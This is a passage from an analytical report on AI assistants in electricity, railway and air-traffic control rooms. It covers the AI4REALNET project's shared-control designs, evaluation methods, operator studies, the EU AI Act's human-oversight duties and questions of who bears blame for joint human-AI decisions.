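The main benefit of these assistants is faster access to information. In the Greek study, the assistant usually returns a result about two seconds after a single typed request, while an operator would need five to eight actions to get the same result from the ordinary dashboard. An assistant like this, running on a separate server, might have found the measurements that FirstEnergy's operators overlooked in 2003, but only if one of them had thought to ask for them.

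Picault and Goubet also see benefits in planning and training. Engineers could study more scenarios than they can set up by hand, and trainees could explore the grid without first learning every program. This would help where experienced operators have little time to teach. But relying on the assistant could weaken a skill that operators need for checking it, because setting up a study by hand teaches people which assumptions matter.

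Language models are hardest to justify for routine questions. The keyword program handled simple requests about as well as a language model in the Greek test, and a form with a menu of lines and hours would avoid most misunderstandings. Language models are more useful for studies with several steps, where a fixed menu soon becomes too limited and engineers usually have hours to review the result.

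During an emergency, checking a reply could take longer than getting it. Designers could speed up the check by highlighting the chosen line on the grid diagram and showing the hour before the calculation starts, so the operator could quickly spot and correct a misunderstanding. Mylonas and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for data sources that the model often confuses. The checking software, rather than the model, would ask the operator which source they meant.

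## AI4REALNET: one design for shared control of three networks

Most AI assistants for control rooms serve a single kind of network. AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, is developing a common design for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. Its budget is about €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a set of slides by Bessa, the project's coordinator. The grid companies RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways and the air traffic company NAV Portugal take part alongside universities, research institutes and software firms. The main objective is to develop a multidisciplinary approach and test AI in cases relevant to industry, according to *Improving the trustworthiness of critical systems with AI*, an announcement by ZHAW, a Swiss university in the project.

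The project has published a detailed design, open-source software and an evaluation plan, but it has much less evidence about how operators perform when using the resulting system.

### Three ways to divide control

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three arrangements between an operator and AI. The table applies them to one of the project's test cases, in which a supervisor has to decide when to split or merge airspace sectors.

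| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control | Analyses the traffic and may suggest sector plans | Chooses a plan and puts it into effect |
| Co-learning | Proposes plans and learns from the supervisor's changes | Tests, corrects and approves plans, and learns from the results |
| Full AI control under human supervision | Changes the sectors by itself | Sets the aims and revises the changes afterwards |

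GridOptions, TenneT's tool for planning switching actions, offers only the first arrangement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to prove reliable before operators try the others. They also reject using the same arrangement for every network, because the best one depends on the task, the situation and the abilities of the people and software.

Mussi and colleagues want the operator to act as a "director" when AI has full control, giving instructions to one or more AI agents, because passive supervisors lose concentration and skill. A grid operator might ask for less power to flow through one region and leave the software to choose the switching actions. This would probably keep people more involved than watching a screen. But Bainbridge's objection to sudden takeovers still applies, because under the framework the operator has to take over detailed control if the software fails, perhaps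 after months of setting only broad aims.

### From an event to a decision

The framework sets out how an event should lead to a decision. In the invented example below, it is 14:00 and a power line will probably exceed its limit at 17:00.

| Stage | AI assistant | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the event | Combines measurements with a simulation and predicts a loading of 108% | Judges whether the forecast is plausible |
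| Understanding it | Shows which solar parks and lines contribute | Knows that a crew is working late at one substation |
| Exploring remedies | Calculates several plans and how uncertain their effects are | Rules out the substation with the crew and tries another idea |
| Deciding | Recalculates the remaining plans | Chooses one |
| Checking compliance | Supplies a record of the advice and the data behind it | Waits for a "regulatory agent" to check the decision |
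| Giving feedback | Uses the choice and its result in later training | Rates the advice and compares the forecast with what happened |

Another function monitors the assistant itself for abnormal behaviour. The operator sees all the information on a "hypervision" screen, which combines the output of separate programs and organises it by task instead of by alarm. The project's prototype has four panels for the network map, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. A sample screen shows a power line at 112% of its limit, with a choice between switching at a substation and reducing a generator's output by 3 megawatts.

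The compliance check is the least convincing step. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the regulatory agent as an officer or authority that checks the final decision against measures of trustworthiness. No outside official could do this in the five minutes an operator has to choose a switching action. In a workable version, software would probably test the decision against fixed limits beforehand, and people would review the records later. The software could confirm that a plan meets the N-1 criterion, but it could not confirm that the operator understood the plan.

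### Four kinds of support for thinking

An assistant that only makes recommendations leaves people to accept or reject them, which often overstrains them, according to Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025), in *The supportive AI framework*. It also teaches them little. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, compare it to a teacher who tells students the answer to a maths problem without helping them understand it. The project therefore proposes four kinds of support:

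- **Transparency** provides information or an explanation. A railway assistant might show how a blocked junction is delaying trains several stations away.
- **Exploration** lets operators test ideas safely. A grid operator could enter a switching plan into a simulation and compare it with the software's plans.
- **Animation** here means prompting people to think. The screen might ask, "Which network indicators led you to expect this outcome?", or warn that a recommended action is new to the operator.
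- **Mirroring** shows operators their own habits. A dispatcher might discover a tendency to favour express trains or to expect delays to clear too quickly.

Hamouche and colleagues fit these into a learning cycle of experience, reflection, forming a general rule and testing it. Suppose a dispatcher expects a delay to clear by 10:30, but it lasts until 11:00. The assistant shows the gap between forecast and outcome (mirroring) and replays the half hour (transparency). The dispatcher notices that two trains were changing crews. The assistant then prompts the dispatcher to write a rule (animation). The dispatcher decides to allow more time whenever crews change during a delay, and tries the rule on earlier disruptions in a simulator (exploration).

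This proposal is a thoughtful response to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but Hamouche and colleagues present no experiment and leave the proof of concept to later studies. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how greater transparency affects response time, workload or situation awareness.

The prompts also take time, so they probably suit training and quiet periods better than emergencies. In *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler compare expertise to a muscle that weakens without continuous exercise. If they are right, operators would need this practice throughout their careers.

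### Designing the job along with the software

AI4REALNET follows socio-technical design, which treats the task, the tool, training, staffing and responsibility as parts of one system. The usual alternative is to finish the algorithm first and then add an interface. The table contrasts the two approaches for an imaginary train-dispatching assistant.

| Part of the job | Interface added to a finished algorithm | Everything designed together |
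|---|---|---|
| Task | Dispatchers approve whatever the algorithm produces | Designers first decide which choices dispatchers should keep |
| Tool | Advice appears in an extra window | Advice appears on the main screen, where dispatchers can change it |
| Training | Staff learn which buttons to press | Staff also practise with wrong advice and with no advice |
| Staffing | Managers give each dispatcher a larger area at once | Managers keep enough staff to work without the assistant |
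| Responsibility | Dispatchers answer for any advice they accept | Dispatchers get the time and information to check what they answer for |

In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues turn this into a method. Designers analyse the task, then list possible AI functions and assess how each would change the person's role. They settle on a meaningful role for the person before going further. In *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler (2025) blame the frequent underperformance of people working with AI on design that neglects motivation. They adapt the Job Characteristics Model, a work psychology theory that people are more motivated when their work is varied and significant and gives them autonomy and clear feedback.

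In a separate European railway project, researchers in the Netherlands simulated automatic train operation, in which software drives the trains. The workload of traffic and network controllers rose because the new information did not match their existing tools and procedures, according to Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026). Deutsche Bahn's dispatchers had a similar problem because advice arrived in a separate window and they had to pass it on by telephone.

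Neither case shows that AI4REALNET's method would have done better, since nobody has built the same assistant both ways and compared the results. The method also takes time from experienced operators, whom control rooms can rarely spare. TenneT limited the first version of GridOptions and gave it a simple interface to speed up development. Starting small and correcting the design with users may work nearly as well, provided managers don't cut staff or change responsibilities first.

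Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, give an example of starting from the task. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. The researchers found that forecasts become more certain as a problem approaches, while the time to act runs out. They therefore designed three ways of working:

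- **A day ahead**, the operator and the software compare remedies under different weather forecasts without committing to a plan.
- **Later, with some hours left**, they refine a set of plans that the operator can carry out in stages as conditions change.
- **In real time**, the operator tells the software which region to search and allows it less than five minutes, then picks one plan.

The three designs come from a study without a trial, so they do not show whether operators would make better decisions.

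### The evaluation plan

AI4REALNET's evaluation plan contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The indicators cover the AI's reliability, adaptability and efficiency, and how well people can work with it. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

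The technical tests run on three open simulators: Grid2Op for electricity, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Programs disturb each simulated network with equipment failures and cyberattacks. Researchers measure robustness (how well the AI keeps working during a disturbance) and resilience (how well it recovers), and an agent may do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an agent normally keeps the most heavily loaded power line at 90% of its limit. A false meter reading leads it to make a bad switching choice, and the loading rises to 108% for 20 minutes before returning to 90%. The rise of 18 percentage points measures robustness, and the 20 minutes measure resilience.

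Tests with people use the prototype screen and measure workload, trust and ease of use. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The answers are easy to collect, but they record how hard the work felt, which may differ from how well the person did it.

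### What operators have reported so far

In May 2026, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* listed the evaluation protocol, technical papers on algorithms and one study of operators among the project's public results, but no report on either validation campaign. According to Bessa's February slides, the project's grid software was due to be integrated on a computer at RTE in April.

The operator study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), tested GridOptions at TenneT. All eight of the tool's users, all senior operators, took part one at a time in the control room. Each answered questions about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. Three later returned for a few larger tasks and then rated workload and usability.

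| Measure | Operators | Average score, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the small tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI decision support | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |

Four operators completed every small task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed. The operators had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it, but positive about its potential to support their work.

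These results show that the operators could use the screen and liked it, but not that GridOptions helped them choose better switching plans, because the study did not compare working with and without it. The advice also contained no deliberate mistakes, so the study cannot show whether operators would notice a bad plan. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a stressful situation might produce different results.

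The workload score is particularly weak evidence. It comes from three people, two of whom the researchers chose because they had done well in the first session. Zero is the bottom of the scale, so the measure could not detect an improvement in a later version. TenneT employees helped run the study of their own company's tool, which may have led operators to rate it more favourably.

The three operators followed almost the same steps, but they sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which switches to change, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time while the tool offers a familiar list of plans. If TenneT later lets the tool generate new plans every evening, the same habit could lead an operator to miss an unfamiliar switching action.

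### Can simulators and indicators show that the pair is safer?

Simulators leave out much of what happens in a control room, including telephone calls, tired colleagues and crews who report the wrong location. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that academic versions of air traffic control often don't match real operations. They propose testing AI agents in the regulator-certified simulator course that trainee controllers must pass, with expert instructors as judges.

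Such a test would be more realistic than an open simulator. But examiners developed it for people, and software may fail in ways that no trainee would, such as handling hundreds of aircraft perfectly and then misreading one unusual message. Open simulators are still useful because researchers can simulate thousands of severe faults that nobody could safely cause on a real network. Neither kind of test replaces a cautious trial in a working control room.

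A long list of indicators creates a different problem. Suppose researchers compare operators with and without an assistant on 62 independent measures, and the assistant has no effect at all. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one apparently significant difference is

$$1-0.95^{62}\approx 0.96$$

Real differences can also be improvements on some measures and declines on others. An assistant might reduce workload and speed up decisions but make operators less likely to notice wrong advice. Adding up the scores would not show whether the network had become safer.

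Measuring many things is useful because a single score could hide this kind of side effect. The researchers could keep all 62 indicators and choose one or two in advance to decide the question. For the grid, they could count how often operators leave the network unable to withstand the next fault, first working alone and then with the assistant, in scenarios that include some wrong advice.

### When AI learns from operators' mistakes

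Co-learning is supposed to teach operators about the network and the limits of the software, while the software learns from their corrections. One of the project's methods, inverse reinforcement learning, works out what goals would explain people's decisions. If a supervisor repeatedly accepts longer flights to keep one sector quiet, the software can infer that low workload there matters more to the supervisor than saving fuel.

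The same process can pass on mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and the operator accepts all the correct ones but catches only 3 of the errors. The software then learns from 97 accepted suggestions, 7 of which are wrong. Automation bias makes this worse, because the operator accepted those 7 partly out of trust in the software, and later training treats that acceptance as confirmation. Operators may also reject good plans because they are unfamiliar, and the plans will stay unfamiliar if the assistant stops suggesting them.

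Mussi and colleagues recommend combining learning with safety limits set by people, so that feedback cannot teach the software to ignore those limits. Developers can also train the software on the results of decisions rather than on approval alone. However, a bad decision can still have a good result. A grid that spends an hour unable to withstand a fault looks healthy if no fault occurs. To discover the mistake, the software would have to recalculate the N-1 criterion for that hour. Developers would also need to test each retrained version before operators use it.

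### Monitoring the operator's stress and attention

Mussi and colleagues also suggest using sensors to collect physiological data from operators. A model personalized to each operator would use the data to estimate stress and mental performance in real time, and the assistant could simplify its display when the operator was overloaded. Hamouche and colleagues propose heat maps of where operators look, including comparisons between operators, so that people can learn from how experts scan the network.

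This could help in an emergency, when an overloaded person may not have time to ask for a simpler screen. But it would give an employer an intimate record of each operator's stress, attention and errors. Managers could use it in appraisals or to assign blame after an accident. Operators who feared this might hide their stress or follow the software's advice to protect themselves, which would also spoil the data.

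The estimates would also often be wrong. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 50 of 1,000 minutes, and the system detects 90% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. It would correctly flag 45 minutes and wrongly flag 95, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. During the false alarms, it would remove information from an operator who could have used it.

Mussi and colleagues envisage an assistant that adapts without the operator explicitly perceiving it. That would be dangerous in a control room. An operator who doesn't know the software has simplified the screen can't tell whether a missing warning means all is well. Operators in Ohio had that problem in 2003. The assistant should at least announce any change and let the operator reverse it.

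To protect privacy, companies could delete the data after each shift and deny managers access to individual records. They could also estimate workload from the number of alarms, calls and switching actions, without attaching sensors to anyone. These counts would not show that an operator was exhausted on a quiet night, but the operator or a colleague could report it.

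## The law on human oversight, and who answers for a joint decision

An operator who acts on bad advice from an AI assistant may later have to explain the decision to an inquiry or a court. The European Union's main law on supervising such software is the AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. Its strictest duties will cover AI that protects the electricity supply. They apply to railways and aviation only indirectly, and may not apply at all to an assistant that only gives advice. The Act regulates companies and does not settle who is to blame for a bad joint decision by an operator and a machine.

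### Why the Act lists the grid but not railways or aviation

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

One entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples from the European Commission, says these uses are listed because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy. The same could be true of railways and air traffic, but the entry does not mention them.

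They come under the product rules instead. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. Railway equipment and civil aviation are in Section B, where the Act applies almost none of its own requirements directly. It mainly instructs the Commission to take those requirements into account when writing detailed rules for each sector. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added this instruction to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law.

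A company that sells learned software for tripping substation equipment will have to meet the AI Act's rules on oversight and accuracy directly. A company that sells learned software for railway signalling will instead follow railway law, which will contain such rules only once the Commission has written them. The instruction to the Commission lets it adapt the rules to the sector and covers only requirements for the system itself, not the Act's duties on the companies that use it. Railways will not necessarily be less safe as a result, because signalling suppliers normally have to meet SIL 4, which is far more demanding than anything in the Act.

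A train-dispatching assistant such as Deutsche Bahn's ADA-PMB may fall outside both sets of rules. Annex III does not cover rail traffic, and ADA-PMB is hard to describe as a safety component when the interlocking system prevents conflicting routes.

### A tool that advises and a tool that acts

Under the amended Act, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or automation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure test can cover software that at first seems unrelated to safety.

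The Commission interprets the entry on infrastructure narrowly in its draft guidelines. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, to be high-risk, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be a "critical entity", a company that a member state has formally designated as essential. The same software would therefore be high-risk at a designated grid company but not at one without that status.

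The table applies these tests to two imaginary tools at a designated company. One recommends switching actions to an operator, and the other carries them out by itself.

| Test | Tool that recommends switching | Tool that switches by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Is its purpose to prevent harm? | Yes if the supplier sells it to keep the grid secure; no if only to cut costs | Yes if it is meant to stop dangerous overloads |
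| Would its failure endanger people or property? | Only if the operator follows bad advice or relies on its silence | Probably, because a wrong action takes effect at once |
| Closest draft example | Software that warns of outages: not high-risk | Software that adjusts traffic lights: high-risk |
| Likely result | Probably not high-risk, but open to dispute | Probably high-risk |

Under the failure test, a tool that switches by itself could be high-risk even if its supplier sold it only to save money. The advisory tool's classification depends much more on how the supplier describes it, since the supplier determines a system's intended purpose. A supplier that wanted to avoid the Act's duties would have a reason to advertise savings and say little about security.

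The Commission's reasoning about the outage-warning tool is also incomplete. The draft treats the tool as low-risk because it only adds to the operator's options and because a false warning does not cause an outage. But a missed warning can be more dangerous than a false one. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was normal, and operators who come to rely on outage warnings could make the same mistake.

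Two other draft examples are hard to reconcile, and a supplier could cite either to support its case. The draft treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. The operator's check seems to explain the difference, yet the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the same guidelines, human involvement does not rule out high-risk status.

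The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, two months before the new definition of a safety component became law.

Under the draft examples, an AI tool that only runs grid studies would probably not be high-risk, so the Act's human oversight rules would not apply to it. Some grid companies already assume that the Act is broader. Picault and Goubet, who are connecting language models to RTE's simulator, write that the Act requires human oversight of AI in grid studies. They also propose that a person explicitly approve every critical action, which is sensible whether or not the law requires it.

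### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the uses in Annex III, including electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products |
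| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. The exemption covers a whole type of system. If one grid company installs a tool in November 2027, another could install an identical copy in 2029 without meeting the new duties. The exemption avoids forcing companies to replace working equipment, but also gives them a reason to keep an old design when a safer one is available. If developers retrain software every month, somebody will have to decide when its design has changed significantly.

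A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated that month. Grid companies still have no official standard for showing that an operator can oversee an AI assistant effectively.

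### What suppliers and users must do

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
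- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias is weak because it concerns only awareness of the bias. A supplier might try to meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it. The law could instead require suppliers to measure how often operators catch wrong advice.

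A stop button also helps less on a grid than in a factory, because the grid still needs control even if the software halts safely. If AI were holding down the voltage during an event like the Iberian collapse, an operator who stopped it would have seconds to take over. To reach a safe state in that case, the AI would have to hand control to simpler automatic equipment.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system resilient to errors, faults and attacks. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also guard against feedback loops in which its biased outputs become training data. An assistant that learned from operators' uncritical acceptance of its advice would have this problem. Unlike SIL 4, the article sets no numerical failure rate.

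Under Article 26, companies that use a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as worded in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before introducing it. Suppliers or users that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

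These duties do not apply to an advisory tool that is not high-risk. Companies that use one have only a general duty, which the 2026 amendments softened, to take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. They need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Aviation's graded scheme and the US grid rules

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades systems by how much authority they have, rather than simply dividing them into high-risk systems and the rest.

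| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone but can alert a person | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

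The paper gives guidance for levels 1 and 2, which becomes stricter as the machine's authority and the harm a failure could cause increase. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications based on this work. An assistant that suggests how to resolve a conflict between two aircraft would be at level 1B and would still need evidence that it was reliable and that controllers could understand it. The AI Act might not require such evidence for a similar assistant on the power grid.

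EASA's scheme seems better suited to control rooms for this reason, but it relies on an accurate description of who is in charge. If a controller formally approves every suggestion but has no time to check any of them, the tool remains at level 1B on paper, although in practice it makes the decisions. EASA would need to reassess a tool after seeing how people use it.

The United States regulates grid companies and their operators but has no special legal category for risky software. NERC's mandatory reliability standards require a company that operates transmission lines to act to keep its part of the grid reliable and to staff its control room with certified operators. Another standard requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm program fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. The company, not the individual operator, pays the penalties for violations, which can exceed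 a million dollars per violation per day.

These duties apply whatever software a company uses, so a supplier cannot avoid them by calling its tool an optimiser. Their weakness is that no one has to test an AI assistant's advice before operators receive it. A certificate shows that an operator knows how to run a grid, but not that the operator knows when a particular assistant is likely to be wrong.

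The contrast with Europe is smaller than it first appears, because the EU's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation already requires TSOs to train their operators and certify them for real-time work. The AI Act adds duties for software. A US company could do the same voluntarily by including each new assistant in its operators' training and assessment.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

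In a well-known 2019 argument about blame in automated systems, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" when people hold the operator responsible for a system the operator could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

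Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public attention focused far more on their errors than on how automation had shaped the task and their skills.

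The argument is persuasive about how blame can be misplaced, but a few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens. Official investigators often look well beyond the operator, as they did after the 2003 blackout. Courts have varied in whom they convict. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers, while Japanese courts convicted two controllers over an earlier near miss.

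A second difficulty is that the nearest person sometimes does have control. It would be wrong to blame the software if an operator with ample time, good information and a clear warning accepts a dangerous plan without looking at it. Elish's argument is a reason to examine how much control the person had, not to excuse every operator who works with automation.

When several people share a task, each may assume that another is checking. This risk is a good reason to name one operator for each decision, but it does not justify blaming that operator for whatever follows, because someone can have the task of making a decision and explaining it afterwards without being at fault for a bad outcome.

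### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" had become common in debates about autonomous weapons after a campaign group introduced it in 2013, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer an account of what such control requires. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains that they built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The process responds to reasons if the person would have stopped on seeing a good reason to stop, and it is not their own if, for example, they acted under hypnosis.

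Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two conditions for a system of people and machines. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

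Dispatching software might hold a crowded train in a hot tunnel to save two minutes elsewhere. If its plan would be the same however hot the tunnel became, it fails the tracking condition, because the passengers' health is a reason that should change the plan. If nobody at the railway understands how the software weighs delay against other harms, the arrangement also fails the tracing condition.

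This account does not require a person to approve every action. An interlocking can meet both conditions, because it reliably serves its purpose of preventing collisions and its engineers understand how it works. A signaller who clicks "accept" without understanding the advice may have less meaningful control than engineers who left the control room years ago. The account therefore suits fast safety equipment better than a rule that a person must always decide. Liu and Xu favour such a rule for high-risk work, where they want AI used only as support. If the rule applied to all automation, it would rule out protection relays, which have to act before a person could react.

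Critics object that the idea is too vague to use. Liu and Xu report that it has no generally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The tracking condition, for example, does not specify whose reasons count. A freight company and a group of commuters may have equally good reasons for wanting their train to go first, and software cannot satisfy both.

The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet. If one engineer understands the system, the condition holds even if the operator on duty does not, and a court may still blame the operator. For learned models, the condition could be too hard to meet, since perhaps no one can predict how the model will respond to an unusual input. One reasonable answer is to require that someone at least understand the model's limits and take responsibility for using it within them.

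### What an operator needs before blame is fair

A manager or a judge can derive a simple test, which neither theory provides, by asking what an operator would have to do to stop a bad recommendation. The operator must first notice that it is bad, which takes information about the network, the skill to interpret it, and enough time before the deadline. The operator must then refuse the advice and do something better, which takes authority and skill. An operator who lacked any one of these could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

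Time is the easiest to calculate. If an assistant makes *n* recommendations an hour and each takes *c* minutes to check, an operator can check them all only if

$$n\,c\le 60$$

If an operator receives 12 recommendations an hour and needs 4 minutes to check each, checking takes 48 minutes and leaves 12 for telephone calls and other work. At 20 recommendations an hour, checking would take 80 minutes. The operator must then accept some advice unchecked, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing a particular error, and more reasonable to blame whoever set the workload.

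People overseeing an assistant have to be able to check it against information from another source. The signallers on the Cambrian lines had the time and authority to stop the trains, but their check relied on the program that had failed, so they saw no reason to do so.

A signaller may have the authority to override the software under the rule book, but that authority is hard to use if they expect to be blamed for every minute of delay that follows. A fair employer would treat a reasonable refusal to follow the software as part of the job, even when the software turns out to have been right.

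These conditions can be partly met, and the operator's responsibility varies accordingly. An operator who had two minutes instead of the five needed for a full check could still have been expected to notice an obvious mistake, such as a plan for the wrong substation. An operator who caused a condition to go unmet, for example by ignoring required training, cannot use that as a full excuse. When the operator did not cause the problem, responsibility moves to the people who could have fixed it. These include designers, who control what the screen shows, and managers, who control staffing, training and the consequences of refusing advice.

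### Whether a legal duty secures these conditions

The table compares the four conditions with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No explicit rule, though oversight must be effective | How many decisions one person may supervise |
| Information | Operators can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Whether they have an independent source to check it against |
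| Authority | Operators can override the system, and their employer gives them authority | Whether they are safe from blame for refusing good advice |
| Skill | Employers choose competent, trained people | How those people keep the skill to work without the system |

The Act does most to secure operators' authority and training, which an inspector can check by looking for an override function and a training record. It does least to ensure that operators have enough time, which depends on staffing and on how quickly events unfold. Regulators could still interpret "effective" in Article 14 as limiting workload, because an operator with 80 minutes of checking to do in an hour cannot oversee the system effectively. A harmonised standard could make this limit explicit by requiring companies to show, in realistic simulations, that operators have time to find planted errors.

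A duty of oversight can also increase the risk that Elish describes. Once a company has named a trained operator as overseer, with the power to override the machine, it can argue after an accident that the operator should have stopped it. More complete records of training and authority make that argument look stronger, even if the operator had 30 seconds to decide. The same law can also help the operator. If the company provided no proper training or support, it broke its own duty under Article 26, and the logs it had to keep may show how little time the operator had.

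Other laws govern compensation and criminal guilt. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so injured people can claim against its maker without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production, which can be a large part of the cost of a blackout. National courts will still decide whether an operator was negligent, and the AI Act does not require them to consider whether the operator had enough time to act.
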